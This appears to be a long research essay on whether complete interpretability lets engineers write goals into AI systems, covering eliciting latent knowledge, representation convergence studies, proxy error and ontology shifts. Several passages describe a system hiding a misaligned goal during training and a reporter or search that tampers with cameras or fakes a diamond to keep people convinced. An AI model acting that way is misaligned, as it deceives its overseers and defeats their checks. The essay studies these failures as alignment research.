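Access to internals helps a lot, but the result still partly applies. It gets rid of the sillier accounts. If Alice's brain visibly predicts what will happen and compares the outcomes, the claim that she wants nothing becomes very strained. Access is less decisive when a mind is divided. A complete scan of a smoker might show one process that makes him reach for a cigarette and another that makes him throw the packet away. Both are real causes of what he does. Most of us would call one his goal and the other a weakness without hesitation, but the scan wouldn't show which is which.

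Asking people what they value doesn't fully settle which goal to write in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift even with the order of the questions. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This leaves open whether the goal should include the answers they gave before or after hearing the argument.

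Armstrong later worked on a way to use the contents of people's minds more directly. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, his plan starts with partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It then sorts these preferences by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into a single ranking of possible histories of the world. The plan makes good use of access to people's minds, but somebody has to choose the rules for combining the preferences, and different rules would presumably give different rankings.

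The theorem shows only that inferring goals requires an assumption. Good assumptions may still be common and easy to state. "When people calmly explain what they want, mostly believe them" is a normative assumption, and it works surprisingly well. Language models have been trained on an enormous number of such explanations, along with people's remarks about each other's motives and mistakes.

### Knowing and caring

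Barnett argues in his post that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said. So a developer who needs a function that scores outcomes by human standards could soon ask a model to score them. He thinks MIRI had treated writing such a function as a hard part of the problem, and should therefore become more optimistic.

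He argues that people can put a question to GPT-4 and use its answer, whereas a system that merely understood morality might lie about it or keep quiet. He doesn't claim in the post that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he doesn't accuse MIRI of thinking that advanced AI would fail to understand people.

According to one commenter, today's systems acquire a rich picture of human values before anyone gives them a goal, so an engineer who wants to write in a goal can point to a concept the system already has. On the older view, people would build an AI out of abstract reasoning ability and it would work out human values later, so the concept the engineer needed wouldn't exist yet when they wrote the goal.

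The standard answer is that a system can know what people value without caring about it. Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had always expected superintelligences to predict people's approval and disapproval easily, and that getting something into an AI's preferences is much harder than getting it into its predictions. Another commenter explains that training should correct false beliefs, because they make a system's predictions fail, but a system with bad values can predict just as well. Suppose developers want a system to make as many diamonds as possible, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will help it calculate pi later, it makes the diamonds and gets full marks.

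The optimists reply that developers choose what training rewards, so if half of the examples test for decent behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour as much as a false belief. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further. He says GPT-4 might conceivably predict morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simple explanation that its good behaviour generalises. Others in the thread ask how anyone could claim to know what GPT-4 does or doesn't care about without knowing how its motives work internally.

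Most of this argument doesn't apply in the thought experiment, because the reasons for thinking that training teaches knowledge more readily than values don't apply to direct edits. Engineers could see whether the system's knowledge of human values drives its actions and, if it doesn't, connect the two. They could also see the diamond-maker's secret interest in pi and remove it. If a system easily learns what humans value, and an edit can make it care about those things, the outlook is much better than MIRI's writings suggest. Engineers would still have to find the right concept in the network, but on this view the network does contain it.

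### What survives of the objection

One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, grants that current language models do care about our preferences, but says the aim was always to get powerful systems to care *robustly*. He means that they should care about nothing else, that their caring should generalise correctly rather than become a pursuit of approval, and that it should hold up when a much stronger search acts on it. The edit meets the first requirement but does less for the other two.

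A network that has learned from people has concepts of several things that usually go together: what is good for people, what they say is good, and what they would rate highly. *AGI Ruin* stresses that people who rate answers make systematic errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. If an engineer makes predicted approval the goal of the search, the goal is slightly wrong in a way that a powerful search can exploit. To choose well, the engineer would have to know which of the network's concepts means "good for people" even where it disagrees with what people would say.

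This is also why answering moral questions as well as an average person may not be enough. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster that such a judge would rate above any good plan. Someone who compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. A system that compares ten million plans has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will pick the disaster if it finds one. The judge is equally good in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the number of plans compared.

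Barnett thinks it's unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says that Yudkowsky, in his essay about wishes, asked only for the judgements that "you would make". A critic in the thread answers that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. That's a little unfair, as others reply, because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model inside the system would have all the system's information. Barnett seems right about a system that considers a handful of plans and asks when it's unsure. The critics have the better case about a system that searches millions of plans for the highest-scoring one, because a model's moral knowledge can be good enough to check plans and still be dangerous to maximise.

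That might favour corrigibility, or something like "low impact", as the target. Yudkowsky would also prefer those, but he doubts that language models have learned the concepts, since they aren't part of everyday human life and people don't have those values. A commenter disagrees, arguing that people do discuss them and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". That is a fair reply for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but it is less convincing for the hard cases MIRI couldn't solve, such as what a system should do when its instructions to accept correction conflict with everything else it was told to achieve, because nobody has written down the right answers for a model to learn.

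A model can also describe what a Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian would each want from a powerful AI. If the engineer asked it which of them to follow, or how to combine them, it would give a thoughtful answer. But an engineer who writes in that answer is choosing to trust the model's judgement over that of everyone who disagrees with it, and they would have to make that choice themselves however well they could read the weights.

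## Can the intended goal be found among the network's own concepts?

Suppose the network's makers agree that a certain diamond must stay in its vault. That goal is easy to state, but an engineer can't type it into the network's search, because the search works with the network's own quantities. Someone has to find the quantity, or combination of quantities, that represents "the diamond is in the vault". This could be difficult even if the network's concepts never changed.

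### Goals that refer to a picture of the world

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the premise that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, much more than about the light that reaches their eyes. People infer these things from the light, so statisticians would call them latent variables. People also care how these things really are, regardless of how they seem. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, even though they may never find out.

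A latent variable is part of someone's model of the world, and that model can be wrong. Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, it isn't clear what would satisfy the wish. An AI that tries to help will predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but if it uses its own, the thing the person cares about may not appear in it.

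Unlike ghosts, most of what people value corresponds to something in the world. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the others, so Wentworth expects even a radically different mind to recognise the pattern. The pointers problem is to work out which quantities in one model correspond to something in the world or in another model, what they correspond to, and how to define "correspond" precisely enough to build an objective on it. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual difficulty in specifying human values, greater than any posed by the values themselves.

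Attempts to avoid the translation go wrong. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Massacres take place in several of these worlds, but only some of the pictures show mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts. The person marks down only those worlds, so the AI learns that people want massacres kept out of the news. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, but that would require predictions people can't make. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval scholar's.

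Complete interpretability provides only the network's half of the dictionary. The models in people's heads remain as hard to read as ever.

### The diamond in the vault

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI operates the vault's defences. One of its networks, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions produce good footage by protecting the diamond, others by tampering with the camera or putting a fake in the diamond's place. The predictor presumably represents this difference somewhere, since it has to work out what happens in the room to predict the footage.

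Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal quantities and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get full marks:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
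- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

The two agree whenever a person could tell what had happened. They disagree when a theft leaves no visible trace, and people can't provide correct answers for those cases because they would be fooled. If someone made the simulator's answer the goal of the search, the resulting system would work to keep people convinced that nothing was stolen.

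Better data helps less than one might hope. A person who secretly plans a camera trick can label that case correctly even if other observers miss it. But a reporter could also get such cases right by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people cleverer tricks, but the reporter could simulate someone who knows those too. The simulating reporter would still fail on a trick that relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors, but nobody can label those cases.

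In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that supports this worry. They consider training that rewards a system when its answers match an evaluator's best guess, and that doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, the training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator, so it can't guarantee an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be a simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its makers divide the world into the same variables, so the theorem holds even without an ontology mismatch. It covers only training based on behaviour, and they suggest feedback from interpretability as a subject for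 future work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about training in general in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He writes that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory data to make a system's goal refer to things in the world rather than to fairly shallow functions of the data. A direct edit avoids this complaint because it doesn't use the data to set the goal.

### What access to the mechanism adds

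The two reporters behave alike in training but are built differently. Christiano and colleagues looked for differences that a training procedure could measure and penalise without anyone having to understand the reporter. One option is to penalise complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor works in terms of fundamental physics, translating from fields to atoms to "three people are in the room" might require a more complex reporter than modelling a person would.

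Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on quantities that the predictor computes late, since the predicted footage comes last and the facts about the diamond should come earlier. This can fail if a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and then steals it. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet settled whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond will be there *or* that people will think so therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, even though its answer is wrong.

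With complete interpretability, an engineer wouldn't need such indirect measures, because they could inspect the reporter to see whether it contains a simulated observer. They could also skip the training and write the translator by hand, as when the predictor records what is at each point in space. This solves the vault problem when people can recognise the network's concepts.

The intended goal is harder to find if the network's concepts don't match ours, a problem called ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues imagine a network that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level of detail. In their comparison, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns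 the results into video. Civilisation might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the rules behind the code, but finding the parts that correspond to ordinary objects might take only a few years, and the right answer might be obvious once somebody found it.

They don't consider this hope good enough, because they want to be able to say *how* people would recognise a correct correspondence. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a related post, says that they don't know how to do direct translation. They fear that searching for any mapping that fits would find the simulator.

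Even a perfect reading of the network can leave more than one candidate for the intended goal. Suppose the engineer finds two quantities in the predictor that fit every ordinary case. One tracks the particular stone the owner put in the vault, and the other tracks whether the vault contains a stone that any jeweller would accept as that diamond. Both are facts about the room, and neither involves a simulated observer. They differ if someone swaps the stone for a perfect laboratory-grown copy. A complete account of the network would show both quantities and the plans for which they differ, but not which one the owner meant.

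That is still a large improvement, because the engineer can describe the swap to the owner and ask about it. Without access to the network, perhaps nobody would have known to ask. The method fails when two candidates differ only on plans that the owner can't follow even after a patient explanation, and a capable system may well consider many such plans.

### The case for shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the most efficient ways of summarising the world are mostly features of the world itself. If it is true, bad mismatches between a network's concepts and ours should be rare. Thane Ruthenis builds on this idea in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), and argues that tools that could read and edit only a system's world-model would be enough for robust alignment, even if its plans, habits and goals stayed opaque. Engineers could find the target in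 the world-model and direct the system's existing search at it. They could also discard everything except the world-model, so that no old goal survives, and train a new decision-maker on top of it, or they could write a search by hand.

Ruthenis also gives a reason to expect the world-model to be readable. A planner can't tell in advance which facts it will need. For example, if an AI argues with someone while playing chess against them, the argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may show how they think, so the AI does better if it can use what it knows about either activity in the other. The system therefore benefits from keeping all its knowledge in a consistent format that every part of it can use, and anyone who works out that format can read the whole model. Habits don't need a common format, so Ruthenis expects them to be messy internally.

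The networks of the time did not fit this description well, as Ruthenis acknowledges. A language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when talking about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects both that researchers had not yet found the real world-model and that the networks were not yet capable enough to need a unified one. Both explanations are plausible, but relying on them makes the argument a forecast about future systems.

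The thought experiment makes the network's plans, habits and goals readable as well as its concepts, which is more than Ruthenis asks for. But it doesn't guarantee that the engineer will recognise the concepts, and Ruthenis's claim depends on that. Ruthenis also accepts that people may be too incoherent and confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite, in which case there would be no such concept to find.

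### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

A related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and researchers have spent much of the past two years testing it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the proposed explanation is that the networks are all learning about the same underlying reality.

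Huh and colleagues tested this by giving 1,024 pictures to an image network and their captions to a language network. For each captioned picture, they listed the ten others that each network represented as most similar, then scored how much the two lists overlapped. Three shared items gave a score of 0.3.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items to choose from. The average score fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, two networks may pick the same neighbours for a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image network may pick cars photographed from the same angle while the language network picks captions that mention the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop. Even 0.008 is far above chance, and agreement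 between images and text held steady when the researchers let the lists of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem, which is that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. Many of the measures rise with a network's width, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that nothing corresponded, measured the similarity again, and used the result as the zero point. After the correction, the trend towards a similar overall layout largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

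*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour test depends only on *which* items are close, while the tests of overall layout also depend on *how* close they are. The paper therefore joined all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links, and compared which pairs were linked. By this measure, the overall structure does become more alike as networks improve, even after the correction for size. Exact distances converge much less, both between neighbours and across the whole collection.

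Comparisons between language models give similar results. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models by correlating the distances between their representations of sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations tend to shrink when the values vary little. The correlation was also about as high within groups of paraphrases (0.50) as across unrelated sentences (0.48), so the models do share some fairly fine distinctions.

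A high similarity score can also come partly from the networks' shared design rather than from what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one common measure, networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). *Beyond Language* (2026) gives the hypothesis more support, though its test is coarse because it covers only 18 concepts. It picks out a small part of each model's activity that represents these concepts, and finds that their arrangement correlates at over 0.77 even between models as different as GPT-2 and Llama.

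Agreement about neighbours holds up in one study but not in another. Koepke and colleagues suggest this is partly because, with only 1,024 items, the nearest ten are still a rough category. Gröger and colleagues also asked whether agreement grows as networks improve, whereas Wu and Khosla measured how much agreement there is.

Fine distinctions matter most for goal specification. Broad agreement between networks is probably enough for an engineer to find "diamond" and "vault". But "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe" are true in nearly all the same situations, so a network is likely to represent them as close neighbours, where agreement is weakest. A low score means that nobody can count on finding a distinction in the same place in two networks. It doesn't show that the distinction is missing, because both networks could contain it and give it different weight.

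These studies also compare networks with each other, while the engineer needs a match between a network and people. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer by studying networks that process brain recordings from six people watching a television series. The networks that captured more information from the recordings were more similar to language models in overall layout, but not consistently so to vision models. Among close neighbours there was no consistent trend. Together, the tests support a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which different learners find the same broad categories, but give little support to a form strong enough for writing goals.

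### Alien or merely fuzzy

Yudkowsky expects much less overlap. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are probably "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking even if we could see them. He cites no measurements. Anthropic's later work on turning activations into text is some evidence against his view, because ordinary English descriptions were enough to reconstruct most of the variation in the activations, though the remaining variation could contain the alien concepts.

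In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ask whether language models use some distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and test the effects of changing it, yet still be unable to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that an idealised network has more possible distinctions than there are finite descriptions. This shows only that such distinctions are possible, and they leave open whether trained models contain any. They add that convergence between networks wouldn't answer this question, because two networks could share a distinction that no person has.

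Alien concepts needn't stop an engineer from writing a goal into a network. If the network has a good concept of the diamond's location, the search can aim at that, even if its plans rely on alien concepts. Alien concepts cause more trouble when the engineer wants to check a plan that depends on them, or when the network has them instead of the concepts the goal needs.

Fuzzy concepts are probably a more common problem. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. To predict text, a language model needs a concept of suffering that matches what people write about it, and people have written far more about toothache than about what shrimps feel. The model's concept could therefore be excellent for toothache and nearly arbitrary for shrimps. Complete interpretability would show how arbitrary the concept is, but couldn't reveal a sharper one that the network never learned.

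People's own concept of suffering is just as fuzzy in the case of shrimps, but people who notice that a case is unclear can stop and argue about it. A search that receives a score for every plan will treat arbitrary scores the same as reliable ones unless somebody builds in a way to tell them apart.

### When a search works on a nearly right concept

Suppose that the engineer has found a good but imperfect concept and made it the goal. The search gives each plan a score

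U = V + error

where V is the plan's true value. Let V and the error be independent, and let both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average plan then has a true value of 0.

If a plan scores 4, how good should we expect it to be? V and the error have the same distribution, so neither is likelier than the other to be the reason for the high score. On average, each contributes half:

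E[V | U = 4] = 4 ÷ 2 = 2

The plan is therefore good, but its expected value is only half its score. With a more accurate concept, whose error had a standard deviation of 0.5, V would account for 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the score, and the expected value would be 3.2.

With errors like these, searching through more plans still finds better ones. About one plan in 430 scores 4 or more. The highest-scoring plan in a million typically scores about 6.9 and has an expected true value of about 3.4. A search with a perfect concept would have found a plan with a true value of about 4.9, so the error loses about 30% of the achievable value, which is a real loss but not a catastrophic one.

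The result changes if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Its middle also looks like a bell, but it produces a value above 5 about once in 16 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million for the standard normal. If the error follows a standard Cauchy distribution and V stays normal, the expected true values are:

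| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the Cauchy error, a plan that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 2. True values above 5 almost never occur, while errors that large are common, so a very high score is almost all error. A search through enough plans will end up with one that is no better, on average, than a plan picked at random. If true value has the heavier tail instead, the highest scores mostly reflect true value, and the search will find a plan much better than a random one.

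Nobody knows which kind of tail a concept inside a capable network would have. The vault example gives some reason to expect the worse kind, because a plan that exploits a flaw in the concept can get the highest score without protecting anything. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Under that assumption, the worst expected result of a very hard search is an average plan. But replacing the diamond in the vault with a fake both raises the error and destroys the value. If the highest-scoring plans are like this, they can be much worse than doing nothing.

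Complete interpretability gives the engineer a partial remedy. They can trace how the winning plan got its score and see whether the score came from the stone's location or from something that usually goes with that location. If they find a flaw in the concept, they can correct it and run the search again. But they can correct only the flaws they recognise, and the next search will favour plans that exploit the ones they missed.

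## Does the goal keep its meaning when the system's picture of the world changes?

When an engineer finds a good concept for the target, that concept belongs to the network as it is today. Capable systems keep learning, and a change in their concepts (an ontology shift) can leave even a once precise goal without a clear meaning.

### A program with nothing hidden

The standard example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because its amount is easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The example therefore avoids both the complexity of human values and the limits of real computers. Even so, Yudkowsky considers such an agent extremely hard to write.

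Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, works through one attempt. The programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so they build an agent that pictures the world as a vast collection of indivisible atoms. It represents each atom as a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent works like this:

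1. It considers every possible universe made of such atoms, and starts by giving simpler universes a higher probability.
2. It compares what each universe predicts with what its webcam shows, and adjusts the probabilities.
3. For each action it could take, it counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms in every universe that might result, and averages the counts by probability.
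4. It takes the action with the highest average.

People wrote every line of this agent's code, and it contains no neural network. The line that counts diamonds counts them correctly in every universe the agent considers.

Then the agent finds evidence that atoms have nuclei made of smaller particles. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The agent can't reach that conclusion, because it considers only universes whose atoms have no parts. It has to find the simplest such universe that would produce the same webcam pictures. According to Arbital, that would be one containing an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the webcam shows.

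On this theory, the diamonds in front of the webcam are only data in the computer's memory, so the agent counts only diamonds outside the simulation. Suppose it can either turn a tonne of graphite into diamond or flash a pattern of lights that has one chance in a trillion of prompting whoever built the outer computer to make a gram of diamond. Converting the graphite adds nothing to the count. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so flashing the lights adds 50 billion atoms on average. The agent therefore flashes the lights, even though the outside universe doesn't exist.

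The agent's limited imagination is not the only thing at fault. Suppose its makers let it consider nuclear universes as well, and it becomes almost certain that it lives in one. The line that counts diamonds still looks for type-6 atoms, finds only protons, neutrons and electrons, and returns zero whatever the agent does. If p is the small probability that remains for universes of indivisible atoms, then

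average count = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (average count in those universes)

The value of p doesn't affect which action ranks highest, so the agent acts as if it were sure that atoms are indivisible, even if p is one in a trillion trillion.

An engineer who read the program carefully could have predicted all this. To prevent it, they would have had to specify what the program should count in a kind of universe nobody had discovered yet.

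A goal defined by the webcam's readings would keep its meaning however the agent's model of physics changed, but the agent could then achieve it by faking those readings, as in the vault example.

According to Arbital, real systems are likely to meet the problem well before anything as dramatic as new physics. A realistic system would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its physics. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places changes of ontology on a continuum with ordinary new situations, such as visiting an unfamiliar place.

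### Carrying a goal over

The rebinding problem is how to restate an old goal in new concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) offers an early proposal for simple models with a fixed list of possible states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of the old model.

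The proposal looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may count as 70% one old state and 30% another. The utility of a new state s is then the average

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r given s) × U(r)

over all the old states r. To find a good φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ here, from old states to new ones. If the two models describe the same world, it should be possible to use either to simulate the other. Someone could start from a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Let T be a model's table of movements for an action and A its table of sensor readings, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. De Blanc's conditions are then

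ψ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ and φ T₁ ψ ≈ T₀ for every action

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀

The operations run from right to left. The mismatch in each condition is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes, which is zero when the two agree. The method chooses the φ and ψ that minimize the total mismatch.

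For example, an agent believes it is in a dark corridor with two squares, and its goal is to stand on the right-hand one. It can step left or right, and stepping into a wall leaves it where it was. Its sensors give the same reading everywhere, so the squares differ only in where each step leads. Then the agent learns that the corridor has three squares.

The two ends match up easily, but the middle square has no exact match in the old model. In the old model, a step right from the left-hand square leads to the right-hand square. In the new model, it leads to the middle. If the middle counts as "left", the agent seems not to have moved. If it counts as "right", a step left from the right-hand square has the same problem. The smallest total mismatch is about 4.68 in either case, but it falls to 4.59 if the middle counts as half of each, and no other split does better.

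| New square | Counts as old left | Counts as old right | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle square is now worth half as much as the right-hand one. That may be reasonable if the agent's makers wanted it close to a machine at the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it to hold a door shut there. When there were only two squares, nobody had to specify which purpose they had in mind. The method bases the middle square's value on how the agent moves, which is unrelated to that purpose.

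The example de Blanc tested turned out better. In it, the corridor grows from four squares to five, and the agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The new middle square again counts as about half of each of two old squares, but both of those had a utility of 0, so the agent still heads for the right end.

Sometimes the method can't choose a map. Suppose a coin lies in a closed box, and the agent can turn it over but can't see it. The old model has the states "heads" and "tails", and the goal is heads. The new model also has two states, A and B, and turning the coin over switches between them. The mismatch is zero whether A is mapped to heads or to tails, so the agent could end up pursuing either side of the coin. It can't use the names of the states to break the tie, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models. An engineer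 could break it by remembering which way up the coin was when the box closed, but neither model contains that fact.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. According to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for rebinding. That claim leaves out de Blanc's method for small models, but it seems right for anything like a real system.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

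Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons, two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon. It forms the same bonds but is heavier. The old goal can't settle the question because it belonged to a picture of the world in which carbon had no parts. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky rules that any number of neutrons will do. That is sensible, but making the ruling requires knowing about neutrons, and nothing about the atoms makes it the correct one.

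Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about greatly. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. A chimpanzee can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language (which can put one sentence inside another). Even if we knew all of these facts for certain, we would still have to decide how much they matter, and anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities makes that decision, whether or not they notice.

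De Blanc's method would presumably count a chimpanzee as some fraction of a person, depending on how well our old model of people predicts the chimpanzee's behavior, which is a strange basis for deciding how much to care about the chimpanzee.

A small difference in such a ruling can greatly change what a powerful system does. Suppose its goal is to create as much personhood as possible, and that a human-like mind takes 100 units of computing power and a chimpanzee-like mind takes 10. If the ruling counts a chimpanzee-like mind as 0.05 of a person, human-like minds yield twice as much personhood per unit, and the system makes only those. If the ruling counts it as 0.2, chimpanzee-like minds yield twice as much, and the system makes no human-like minds. Complete interpretability would show which number the system is using, but not which number is right.

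In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several. Arbital suggests separating these cases, so that the agent would at least keep counting ordinary carbon-12 as carbon and would ask people about the unusual ones.

### Making the edit again

With complete interpretability, the obvious remedy is to find the target again after every change and repeat the edit. Engineers would need to recognise the target among the new concepts before the system acts on a goal that has lost its meaning. That might be feasible. Arbital describes ontology shift as one of the problems developers are more likely to avoid in practice, if they can read the changes fast enough or if routine changes leave some levels of the system's picture intact.

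If the system's picture of the world changes too fast for people to keep finding the target in it, a program could do the searching. Each time the picture changed, the program would look for anything that fits a description, rather than for a particular entry. The description might be an object made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons that shares electrons with four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement. This works only while the description still applies, so people must already know what the target looks like at the new level. This description also excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even if nobody has considered whether carbon-14 should count.

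### Letting the system ask

The system could also stop and ask its makers what they meant. This would work only if the system noticed that its goal had become ambiguous, and its makers understood the question and had an answer. They could probably answer a question about carbon-14, but they might disagree about chimpanzees.

The system would also have to identify its makers after its physics changes. If its instructions describe them as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, they will disappear from its picture of the world, along with diamonds, when it learns that atoms have parts. A commenter on Arbital's article doubts this would happen, because the system could use the same method that first taught it what a programmer is to learn this again under the new physics, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust by themselves. The commenter thinks the whole problem arises because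 the diamond example is so simple that it tempts people to write the goal directly into a fixed model of the world.

This is a good objection to the program with the type-6 atoms, which nobody would build. It applies less clearly to an engineer who edits a goal into a network, because that engineer ties the goal to one internal quantity. If the system later represents diamonds differently, the goal may stay attached to the old quantity. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

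### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Engineers could avoid most rebinding by choosing target concepts that any good picture of the world would contain. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some hope that such concepts exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one picture to another.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them differently. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. The die's bias is a latent variable in Alice's model. Such a variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

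- *Mediation*: once you know the variable, one part of the world tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it well from any small region, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one.

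Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then any variables of Bob's that also satisfy mediation determine it. Everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's variables, and that includes Alice's variable, because it can be recovered from either part. The reverse also holds. Bob could use a full description of either part as his variable, so if Alice's variable must follow from anything Bob might use, it has to follow from each part alone.

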